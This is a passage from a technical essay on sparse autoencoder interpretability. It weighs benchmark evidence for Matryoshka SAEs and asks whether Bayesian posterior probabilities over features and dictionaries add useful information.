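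The claim that Matryoshka features isolate concepts better relied on SCR and TPP, so the audit removes most of its support. Vafaii and colleagues found no such advantage on RAVEL, a more reliable test of a similar ability. The probing advantage is also less certain. Bussmann and colleagues found it at every L0, but they used the older, noisier version of the test. Vafaii and colleagues found almost no difference on the version with 113 datasets, although they used larger dictionaries and mostly higher L0s, so the advantage may be limited to sparser codes.

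Chanin did not audit the absorption score, because it diagnoses one specific fault and does not measure overall quality. Bussmann and colleagues found an almost tenfold difference in absorption, and their artificial data showed the same effect. Chanin's audit also did not cover the similarity between feature directions.

The audit and the benchmark are not fully independent, since Chanin is also an author of *SynthSAEBench*. If real activations differ greatly from the benchmark's artificial ones, a test that fails on the artificial data might still be informative about a language model. But such a difference would not explain why SCR and TPP also got worse during training on Gemma-2-2B.

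### What a posterior could add

Unlike an SAE, a Bayesian model can give the probability that a feature is present in an input and the probability that the feature belongs in the dictionary.

The applied studies made little use of this information. For the 52 diagnostic criteria, Ruiz and colleagues treated a feature as present when its probability was above 0.5. If a feature had probability 0.6 for each of 1,000 people, this rule would assign it to all of them, although the expected number of people with the feature is only 600. Austerweil and Griffiths based their predictions on the single most probable set of features. Neither study tested whether the probabilities help people understand the features.

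Uncertainty about a feature's direction would matter only for very rare features. Suppose an active feature's value is 12 times the standard deviation of the noise, as in the earlier estimate for Gemma-2-2B, and that everything else about the inputs is known. After m activations, the expected squared error of the estimated direction is about 16/m, relative to a true length of one. The cosine similarity with the true direction is then roughly

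1/√(1 + 16/m)

This is 0.71 after 16 activations and 0.95 after 160. In the smaller Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, features outside the first group would activate about 140,000 times on average over 500 million inputs, so the uncertainty is negligible.

There is more uncertainty about which of several dictionaries is right, and a posterior can be badly misleading about this. If the true and absorbed dictionaries fit the data equally well, the IBP prior usually favours the absorbed one so strongly that the posterior assigns almost no probability to the true one.

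Training several SAEs provides another check, since a feature that appears in all ten runs deserves more trust than one that appears in only one. But training could reproduce the same absorbed feature every time, so a stable result, like a high posterior probability, is not enough to show that a feature is true.

Probabilities for individual inputs seem more useful. In the wet-lawn example, a reader who sees a 0.065 probability that the sprinkler was on knows that this is unlikely but possible, while a single code would only record the sprinkler as off. Researchers could test the benefit by showing people the same features with and without these probabilities and comparing how well they predict the effect of removing a feature from the model.
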